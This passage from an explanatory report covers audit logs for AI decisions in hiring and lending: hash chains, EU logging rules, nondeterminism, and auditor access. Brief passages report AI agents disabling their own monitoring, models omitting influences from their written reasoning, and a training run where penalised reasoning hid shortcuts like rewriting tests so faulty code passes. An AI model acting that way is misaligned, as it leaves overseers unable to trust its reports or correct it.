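fingerprint of entry *i* = H(content of entry *i*, fingerprint of entry *i* − 1)

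H is a hash function, usually SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 256 bits. Even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different result. A toy hash is enough to show how the chain works. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the applicant's score in hundredths, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 0.

| Entry | Score | Calculation | Stored fingerprint |
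|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7 × 0 + 70 = 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 7 × 70 + 61 = 551 | 51 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 7 × 51 + 58 = 415 | 15 |

Entry 2 records the score of the woman who applied to be a warehouse manager. If the employer changes that score to 0.41 to make her claim look weaker, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 70 + 41 = 531. The last two digits, 31, don't match the stored fingerprint of 51. If the employer also replaces the 51 with 31, the mismatch moves to entry 3, where the calculation now gives 7 × 31 + 58 = 275, so the fingerprint should be 75 instead of the stored 15.

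The toy function has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a different score with the same fingerprint would be easy to find. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two pieces of data that share one.

### Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end

The employer in the example could also change entry 3's fingerprint to 75. The whole chain would then be consistent again, and an auditor who saw only this version would find nothing wrong. Someone could rebuild a chain of 100,000 entries in roughly five seconds at the speed of the recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, which took about 48 microseconds per entry with its hash chain.

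The employer could also delete entry 3, or entries 2 and 3, leaving a shorter chain in which every fingerprint is correct. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, but this holds only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events. They edited or deleted an event at ten positions, and the hash chain exposed nine of the ten changes. It missed the change to the last event because there was no later event to check it against. The 90 percent detection rate therefore depends on the positions they chose. If someone edited a random event in that log without recalculating the later fingerprints, the chain would miss the change only one time in 10,000. It would never catch an insider who recalculated them all. The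 chain alone also detected none of the "forks", in which the log's owner keeps two versions with the same beginning and shows them to different people.

The remedy is to send fingerprints to someone the log's owner doesn't control, which engineers call anchoring. If the employer had sent the number 15 to an outside auditor on the evening of 3 March, the auditor could detect the change because the rebuilt chain ends in 75 instead. The auditor could detect a shortened chain in the same way. The auditor needs only the latest fingerprint, because it depends on every entry before it. The auditor can't read any applicant's details from that fingerprint.

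Anchoring protects log entries only against changes made after their fingerprint is lodged. An employer that lodges a fingerprint every evening can still rewrite that day's entries in the afternoon, and one that lodges its first fingerprint after a complaint arrives could already have altered the entries the complaint concerns. Someone also has to notice if the fingerprints stop coming. The outside party holds no copy of the log, so if the employer loses or destroys the entries, the fingerprint proves only that they once existed. Anchoring also cannot detect decisions that were never logged, or entries that were false when the software wrote them.

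The outside party can be an auditor, a timestamping service or a public log. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network, based on assumed fees, which fluctuate. At one event per second, batches of this size would leave at most about 100 seconds of entries unprotected. The researchers consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed in advance on anyone they all trust. An employer and its regular auditor, for example, could use email instead.

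### Checking one entry and deleting another

A regulator may want to verify one applicant's entry without seeing everyone else's. Beshane uses a Merkle tree for this, as do Bindschaedler and colleagues. The software hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint remains, which the owner stores externally. To prove that an entry belongs to the batch, the owner supplies the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. A batch of 100 entries needs 7 of these fingerprints, and a batch of 100,000 needs 17. In Beshane's tests, checking a proof for the larger batch took about 4 microseconds.

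Deleting personal data is harder, because removing an entry breaks the chain. The Agent Flight Recorder therefore chains only the fingerprints and some basic facts, such as the time, and can store the content separately in encrypted form. Destroying the encryption key makes the content unreadable while the chain stays intact. However, all the keys for a batch derive from one batch key, so if someone can still derive a single applicant's key after it is destroyed, they can still read that applicant's content. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this method satisfies European data protection law.

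### Saving an entry before confirming the decision

A log can also lose entries without any dishonesty. Suppose the hiring software sends a rejection email before saving the log entry from memory to disk. If the power fails in between, the applicant has a rejection and the employer has no record of it. Beshane argues that no design avoids both this risk and a delay. A system that confirms a decision before saving the entry may lose the entry in a crash, and one that saves first has to wait for the disk.

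Beshane measured the wait with a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a fixed rule and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a field for whether the entry was safely on disk when the software issued it. The figures are for four requests at a time on one Apple computer:

| | Median wait | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Check the rule, keep no record | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
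| Create a signed record but do not wait for the disk | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Wait until the record is on disk | 16 ms | about 242 |

Waiting for the disk made the system about 112 times slower. Handling more requests at once did not help, because the software writes entries one at a time to keep them in order. The median wait doubled to 32 milliseconds with eight requests at once.

This slowdown usually matters little for decisions about people. At 242 per second, the prototype could record 200,000 job applications in about 14 minutes. Instagram reported 5.5 million moderation decisions for one day, an average of 64 per second. That is also within the prototype's capacity, though peaks could exceed it and a working service would have other delays. The slowdown matters more for systems that must answer within a few milliseconds.

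The prototype also stops accepting requests if it fails to save an entry, since continuing would leave a gap in the numbering. If an employer copied this design, a full disk would halt its hiring software. The log is saved on only one machine's disk, so a fire or theft could still destroy it.

Beshane rebuilt the system after an earlier paper on it reported performance that the released software did not reproduce. The new figures come from a single author's test of one component, but an engineer would expect the large gap between memory and disk.

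Anyone who keeps a receipt can also demand that the operator produce the matching entry. If the employer attached a receipt to every rejection email, thousands of applicants would hold evidence that the employer could not secretly delete.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs must make it possible to record events relevant to three purposes:

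- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

The article specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as software that searches for faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the provider has to work out what to record for the three purposes. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide, matches these purposes to different records. A log of individual decisions serves all three, but tracing a fault back to the training data also requires records of training runs and dataset versions. The article does not mention hash chains or any other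 protection against tampering.

Providers and deployers must also keep the logs they control. Deployers must keep them for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*. This source is a company's unfinished compliance notes, and it wrongly presents the biometric list as a minimum for all high-risk systems. Article 19 of the Act as adopted in 2024 sets the same minimum period for providers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. If the hiring tool runs on the provider's servers, the provider may control the logs, and the employer would need a contract that gives it access.

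Six months is short for some of the checks in earlier sections. An employer could delete January's entries in July and have nothing from that month for a yearly bias audit in December. The monitor for COMPAS had to store scores for two years before it could compare them with reoffending.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*, the Council approved a postponement on 29 June 2026, and the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, as do the Act's data rules. AI systems built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, generally have until 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, lists the late preparation of technical standards among the reasons.

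Many existing tools may remain exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm summary, explains that a stand-alone system placed on the market before the new date must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in early 2027 and leaves it unchanged might therefore never have to meet the logging rules. To prove that the tool is unchanged, the employer would need a reliable record of versions, which the logs are partly meant to provide.

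### The unfinished logging standards

Two technical standards will fill in the details: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that builds on it and links it to Article 12. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the international text had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment.

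According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an earlier draft of the international standard called for log entries during routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. The entries would include times, details of errors, how the system recovered from them and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft set no fixed format, so two providers could both follow it and produce logs that an auditor cannot easily compare.

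The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability narrowly, as logs that should allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A hiring tool could meet that test even if its log left out the information needed to explain one person's rejection. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the provider must plan to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. How long the provider must keep a hiring tool's logs could therefore depend on whether losing out on a job counts as irreversible harm.

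CEN, the European standards body, lists 30 May 2027 as the standard's publication date, about six months before the duties begin. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the usual formal vote if the comment stage goes well. The comments would then be addressed only in the next version. After publication, the European Commission reviews the text and, if satisfied, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The standard has legal effect only after this listing, when regulators presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the Act it covers. Most providers of hiring tools will assess their own compliance, and if the Commission's review runs past December 2027, they will have to start doing so without that presumption.

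## What a log cannot show about a decision

A company can chain its log entries and store the fingerprints with an outside party, and its log can still mislead whoever investigates a complaint. Suppose a woman applies for a $12,000 car loan. The lender's software sends her payslips and bank statements to a language model run by another company. The model works out her income and debts and recommends rejection, and a loan officer confirms it. The log entry records a monthly income of $2,900, monthly debt payments of $1,300, the reason "debt payments too high for income" and the name of the officer who approved the rejection.

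Her payslip shows an income of $3,900. The model misread a digit, so the log entry puts her debt payments at 45 percent of her income when they are 33 percent.

An investigator has four separate questions about this entry, and each needs different evidence:

| Question | What could be wrong | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone alter the entry? | After she complains, the lender raises the recorded debt payments to $1,500 | A hash chain with fingerprints held elsewhere |
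| Did the software enter every event? | It called the model twice and logged only the second answer | The model provider's own record of calls |
| Was the entry true when the software wrote it? | The recorded income is $1,000 too low | The original payslip |
| Does the entry explain the decision? | Something other than her debts led the model to recommend rejection | Reruns with one fact changed |

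Tamper detection shows only whether anyone altered the entry after it was recorded. A hash function produces a valid fingerprint for either $2,900 or $3,900, so an auditor who checks the chain will find this entry intact. The lender can't edit the figure without breaking the chain, so the mistake stays in the log and the lender has to add a correcting entry.

### Gaps between the lender and the model's provider

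Suppose the lender's connection failed during the first call to the model. The model recommended approval, but the answer never reached the lender. The lender's software tried again, received a recommendation to reject and logged that. Numbering the log entries would not reveal the missing answer if the software assigns a number only when an answer arrives. The same weakness would let a dishonest employee repeat a request until the model gave the desired answer, and log only the last attempt.

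The provider's records could reveal the missing call. If the lender's log for June contains 10,000 calls and the provider's bill lists 10,060, the log is missing 60. An auditor can identify those calls only if both companies recorded the same request number for each call. Matching totals would not rule out a decision that the lender made without calling the model.

Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail to work with partial information because no single organisation controls the whole life of a language model. They recommend that a company record how it accesses the model and which licence terms apply, as well as the model version. Many companies have this information only in scattered configuration files, engineering tools and emails. In an international research agenda on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division of responsibility for software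 agents among developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. They conclude that none of these can ensure on its own that an agent is reliable.

Agents create a further gap when they pass work to one another. A loan officer might ask one agent to assess an application, that agent might ask a second to check the applicant's credit history, and the second might query a credit bureau. Tallam (2026) notes in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* that ordinary access controls typically keep only the most recent caller in such a chain, so the record would name the second agent and omit the officer. Tallam's design records the whole chain and gives each agent no more authority than the one before it. A prototype of its core could reconstruct the evidence in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested the full system with live agents.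 An agent may also weaken the monitoring meant to record its actions. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had done so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

A log can also record the correct model name without showing which version made the decision. Providers often offer a general name that always points to their latest version, alongside dated names for fixed versions. A lender that uses the general name may get a different model from one day to the next while the name in its log stays the same. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, and accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent.

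Using a name that includes a date reduces this problem, though the lender still relies on the provider not to change anything behind that name. Regularly rerunning the same set of past applications, as the employer could do with its hiring tool, would help the lender notice a change but not identify what had changed.

### When someone can rerun a decision

One way to check the log is to rerun the decision. If the lender used a simple scoring formula, it could do this exactly, as long as it had kept the formula, the software, the cut-off and the applicant's data as they stood on the day of the decision. It could not rely on a credit report downloaded in September to rerun a decision made in June, because the applicant may have paid off a debt in between.

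A language model's decision is harder to check by rerunning it, because the model usually generates each word partly at random. If the investigator sends the woman's file to the model 100 times and it recommends rejection 70 times, the model would reject her about 70 percent of the time, give or take 9 points. A single rerun would have about a 30 percent chance of recommending approval, so an approval would not prove the log false. Because of the same randomness, she might have got the loan if she had applied a minute later.

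Engineers can make the model always pick the most likely word instead of choosing at random. The same prompt may still produce different answers because computers round numbers as they add. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. On a busy server, the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the computer is handling. Occasionally the rounding difference changes which word is most likely, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

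In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to an open-weight model 1,000 times with the random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on other requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly.

A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could make the same change and keep a copy of the model for as long as it needs one. But a lender that rents a model depends on the provider still offering the old version when a complaint arrives. If the provider has retired that version, nobody outside the provider can rerun the decision, even with a carefully kept log.

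### Written reasoning as evidence

The reason in the log, "debt payments too high for income", came from the model. Many models also write out their reasoning before answering, and a lender could save that text as an explanation. But the answer depends on everything the model has read as well as what it has written. Her payslip includes her name and address, and either could have influenced the recommendation without appearing in the reasoning.

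Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, for instance by attributing an answer to a professor, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

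Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives Google's account of a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a good score without doing the task properly, such as rewriting a software test so that faulty code passes. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

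Counting suspicious words in this run would have shown a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse. If the 26 percent increase reflects the number of shortcuts, shortcuts the model did not mention became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 = 4.1). In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

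Some models can also leave things out of their reasoning when someone tells them to. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of forum posts, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist. Newer models may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more of its reasoning in internal calculations instead of written steps.

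Written reasoning is still worth saving. Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. A lender has good grounds to investigate if a model writes that an applicant's neighbourhood makes her a bad risk, but cannot conclude that the neighbourhood played no part just because the reasoning does not mention it.

Changing one fact and rerunning the decision gives better evidence of a cause. Suppose the investigator does this with the loan application:

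| What the model receives | Rejections in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| The original file | 70 |
| The same file with the income corrected to $3,900 | 12 |
| The original file with an address in a richer area | 68 |

The misread income clearly mattered. Changing the address made a difference of two rejections, which could easily be chance. If the new address had cut the rejections to 45, that would have been strong evidence that the address influenced the model, regardless of its stated reasoning. The test applies to the model as it runs today and measures how a fact changes the odds, so it can't establish what caused the one answer in June.

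The European Union's Court of Justice accepted a similar kind of explanation in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, that arose when a mobile phone operator refused someone a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a complex formula would not be an adequate explanation, but that telling the person how different personal data would have changed the result might be. In the United States, a lender must be able to give a rejected applicant specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually considered. A lender that copies the model's stated reason into a rejection letter without testing it may not meet this requirement.

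### What a logged approval establishes

The officer's name in the log shows that someone using the officer's account clicked a button, but not that the officer opened the payslip, which would have revealed the mistake.

In 2023 ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that software at Cigna, a US health insurer, picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis on an approved list, and company doctors signed off the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine care that patients had already received. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and a log listing only the doctors' names would have shown more than 300,000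 denials approved by qualified people.

Reviewers who do look at a case may still defer to the software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch, Xue Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 percent of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The participants knew they were in a study and had no patients waiting, so they may have been more careful than a busy loan officer.

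A lender cannot measure the quality of review from how often its officers disagree with the model. If an officer confirms 98 percent of recommendations, the model may be right 98 percent of the time, or the officer may be approving everything. To find out which, the lender could add 50 files with a misread income to the officer's normal work, count how many the officer catches, and cancel any decisions made on those files. If the officer caught ten, the review would be missing four fifths of such mistakes.

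Edits are another source of evidence. Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented health system whose software drafts doctors' notes and suggests follow-up care. After delays in following up abnormal test results, investigators want to know how often doctors accepted the suggestions with hardly any changes. They can't tell from the final notes alone, so the software must also save its drafts for comparison.

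### The Tesla crash data

An investigator can use a record only if the company that holds it produces it. The outcome of a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida depended partly on this problem. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

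Thadani and Siddiqui report in the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car immediately uploaded a "collision snapshot" to Tesla, which included what its cameras had detected. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. When the victims' side later sought the data, Tesla said it did not have them.

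About two months after the crash, a police investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told the investigator that the data were corrupted. The technician testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot. Tesla later withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.

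In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the computers from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was working for the plaintiffs, objected that this could destroy evidence. Starting the computer can trigger automatic processes, including software updates. The hacker worked from a forensic copy instead and within minutes found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

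An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the copy of the data in the company's central database. Tesla said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge found too little evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent on recovering the data.

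In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable and ordered it to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). In July, while the case was on appeal, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

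A hash chain would not have solved this problem, because the dispute was over whether the data existed and who could produce them. The plaintiffs succeeded because a second copy survived in police custody, along with the server's confirmation. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that the same recovery would be impossible after a crash today.

The recovered data also left the cause of the crash in dispute. The car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or 1.3 seconds at the speed it was traveling. Tesla's lawyer argued that the recording showed McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued from the same recording that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending.

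### Keeping enough detail without keeping everything

All these checks need more data than a basic log contains. To rerun the loan decision, the lender has to keep the woman's bank statements, which may include payments to a clinic, a church or a trade union. The model's provider may hold another copy, and every extra copy increases the risk of theft. To find out whether the officer read the file, the lender has to record what the officer does on screen, which amounts to monitoring employees closely all day.

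European data protection law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances. Exceptions to that right include cases where another law requires the data or someone needs it for a legal claim. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for logs does not require a lender to keep every document the model read. US rules for credit go further. Lenders must generally keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

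A lender can reduce the conflict by keeping some records longer than others. It could keep the short entry, with the figures, model version and outcome, for two years, and delete the bank statements earlier where the law allows. If an applicant complained, it would have to stop deleting their documents immediately. But if it kept full details only for people who complained, an auditor would have nobody to compare them with. The lender could solve this by keeping a random 1 in 20 of the other applications in full and deleting the documents for the remaining 95 percent.

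Keeping a hash of a deleted document preserves a little of its value as evidence. If the woman still has the payslip file she uploaded, the lender can hash it again and confirm that it is the file the model read. A new scan of the same payslip would have a different hash, so the lender couldn't use the hash to match it to the original. Once every copy is gone, nobody can check the recorded income against the payslip or rerun the decision from it.

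Detailed logs are worth keeping because they can help the few applicants who complain. Most don't, so critics can fairly object that much of this data will never help anyone. A log that recorded only "rejected" would have taken up less space and exposed less of the woman's life, but she would have had no way to discover that the lender had her income wrong by $1,000 a month. The entry includes the lender's figure of $2,900, so she can disprove it with a single payslip.

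## What outside auditors may see, and who pays them

The loan applicant could disprove the lender's figure because she had her own payslip. Outside auditors seldom have evidence of their own, so what they can establish depends on what the company lets them see. For the hiring tool in the earlier example, four levels of access would lead to quite different audits:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can confirm | What the auditor has to trust |
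|---|---|---|
| Published documents, such as a bias audit summary | Whether the required figures are there and agree with one another | That the figures describe the tool in use |
| Test queries | How the tool scores made-up applications, and whether a different name changes the score | That the employer uses the same version, and that the tool handles tests like real applications |
| Decision records | Selection rates and impact ratios for the people in the records | That the records are complete and true |
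| The model and its training data | How the tool calculates a score, what its labels mean and whom the data leave out | That these are the model and data behind the live tool |

The last level does not include the other three. An auditor with a copy of the model and the 200,000 old applications could study how the tool calculated the warehouse applicant's score of 0.61, but only the employer could tell the auditor about the 0.65 cut-off and the other applicants.

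### Whether test queries are enough

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need much more than black-box access, which only lets them query a system. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internal calculations, and outside-the-box access covers training data, code, internal tests and details of how a company uses the system. The paper is mainly about large general-purpose models, but several of its arguments also apply to a hiring tool.

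An auditor limited to queries can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. An application form with 40 yes-or-no questions has about a trillion possible sets of answers. If the tool gave top marks to anyone who mentioned a particular golf club, the auditor would discover this only by happening to enter the club's name.

White-box access makes the search faster. For a neural network, an auditor can calculate the gradient, a list of how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. One calculation covers every input. With queries alone, the auditor has to change the inputs one at a time, and would need 1,001 queries to get roughly the same information about a model that takes 1,000 numbers. Casper and colleagues point out that some black-box methods do this, much less efficiently than calculating the gradient directly.

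Queries can also reveal a failure, but they can't establish that there are none. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor with internal access could train a small classifier to guess a user's politics from the numbers inside the model. If the classifier fails, the chatbot probably isn't adjusting its answers to the user's politics. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a hiring tool encodes applicants' sex. But the classifier may fail because it is too weak, and a tool can encode a person's sex without using it in the score. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

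Both sides of this debate have a stake in the outcome. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as input/output testing, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models and would benefit from deeper access.

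*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for query tests. Auditors can repeat them easily, use them on any kind of model, and test situations that have not yet come up in practice. Unlike a general description of the system under audit, they also produce evidence about that specific system. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues say, since they also consider queries useful.

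The two papers differ more on how far to trust the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This holds only if the company treats the auditor's queries like everyone else's. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

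Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run tests on a company's servers without copying the model, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality agreements. They compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. For a hiring tool, the training data may be the harder problem, because they contain other people's job applications.

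### Paired applications

In a paired test, an auditor sends an employer two applications that differ in only one respect, such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. The auditor doesn't need the employer's permission, and the test works whether software, a recruiter or both make the decision.

The test compares how the same job opening treats the two applicants. Suppose researchers send 500 pairs to one company:

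| | Black-sounding name gets a reply | Black-sounding name gets no reply |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name gets a reply | 110 pairs | 30 pairs |
| White-sounding name gets no reply | 10 pairs | 350 pairs |

The company replies to 28 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 24 percent of the others. If these were two unrelated groups of 500, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15 percent of the time. But the applicants are paired, and the 460 pairs in which both got the same result give no information about the effect of the name. In the other 40 pairs, the company replied only to the applicant with the white-sounding name 30 times and only to the other applicant 10 times. If the name made no difference, either result would be equally likely in each of these pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 0.2 percent of the time.

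Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the large paired experiment that Bommasani and colleagues cited. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, they describe sending 83,643 fictitious applications to 108 companies that were in the Fortune 500 or owned by a company in it. For each company, they aimed to find 125 entry-level jobs, each in a different US county, and to send four pairs of applications to each job. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

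Software varied the applicants' schools, past jobs, ages and other details, because two otherwise identical applications might have aroused suspicion. It assigned these details at random so that the differences would average out over thousands of applications.

Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. After the researchers adjusted for other characteristics, the gap was 2.1 percentage points, or 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names. Because the researchers assigned the names at random, the names must have caused the gap. The researchers also compared first names within each race and sex and found no significant differences that would suggest employers were reacting to something else about particular names.

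The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should produce about one false alarm among them. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

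### What the names leave unexplained

Kline and colleagues say they cannot tell from their analysis which policies or practices produced the gaps. The cause at a given company could be one biased rule at headquarters or many recruiters who each prefer certain names. Racial gaps were smaller at companies that called applicants from a few central phone numbers, which suggests that how a company organises recruitment matters, but the researchers did not assign companies to central or local recruitment at random.

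The gaps varied little between the outside vendors that ran the companies' hiring websites, so the researchers think screening algorithms are unlikely to explain why some companies discriminated more than others. The algorithms could still be biased, because a bias shared by every vendor's software would widen the gap at all the companies and would not show up in a comparison between vendors.

An auditor who could query the hiring software directly could rerun the same file with only the applicant's name changed, as with the address in the loan example. Comparing the result with the employer's replies would help separate the software's effect from the recruiters'.

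A paired test also misses rules that disadvantage a group without using names. A tool that rejects everyone with a year-long gap in employment would treat both applicants in a pair alike, even if it screened out far more women than men among real applicants. Some companies in the experiment required personality tests or other assessments, which the researchers filled in so that every applicant would pass. They therefore could not have detected an assessment that real Black applicants fail more often.

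The experiment also did not follow anyone to an interview or a job offer. It covered only entry-level jobs at companies that posted enough of them on accessible websites, and the researchers had to drop some companies from later rounds because of new technical barriers on their sites. Kline and colleagues suggest that regulators use such results to choose whom to investigate, but they consider it unclear whether the statistics alone could win a discrimination case.

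### Records that leave people out

A company that recognises test queries can answer them more carefully than it answers the public's. It can also skew an audit of past decisions by choosing which records to hand over. For example, an employer's tool might advance 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.7. If the employer leaves 200 rejected women out of the file, a tenth of all the records, an auditor who calculates correctly will get a selection rate of 350 ÷ 800 = 0.44 for women and an impact ratio of 0.875, which passes the four-fifths rule.

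A company can give outside researchers incomplete data by accident. Social Science One, a research group, gave academics access to Facebook data on how people used links on the site. The data covered every web address shared publicly at least 100 times since the start of 2017, with counts of views, clicks, shares and reactions, according to *Addendum to: Research note* in the journal Misinformation Review. On 10 September 2021, Facebook announced that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. The remaining users had engaged with political pages enough for Facebook to estimate their views, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

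Such a gap could seriously distort research on misinformation. If 4 percent of politically active users clicked on a false story and 1 percent of the others did, the data would show a rate of 4 percent instead of the true 2.5 percent. Gary King, who co-chaired Social Science One, said that dozens of papers had relied on the data, according to Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. He added that some of the errors might cause few or no problems, but that nobody could tell until Facebook supplied corrected data.

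Engadget reported that the error came to light because of a transparency report Facebook released in August 2021. The report gave researchers a second set of figures to compare with the first, much as an auditor can check a lender's log against the model provider's bill. Hiring records could likewise be checked against a job board's count of the applications it forwarded.

### When the audited company pays

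The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor known for giving tools failing grades may struggle to win the next contract. Credit rating agencies have the same problem, since the sellers of bonds pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later collapsed.

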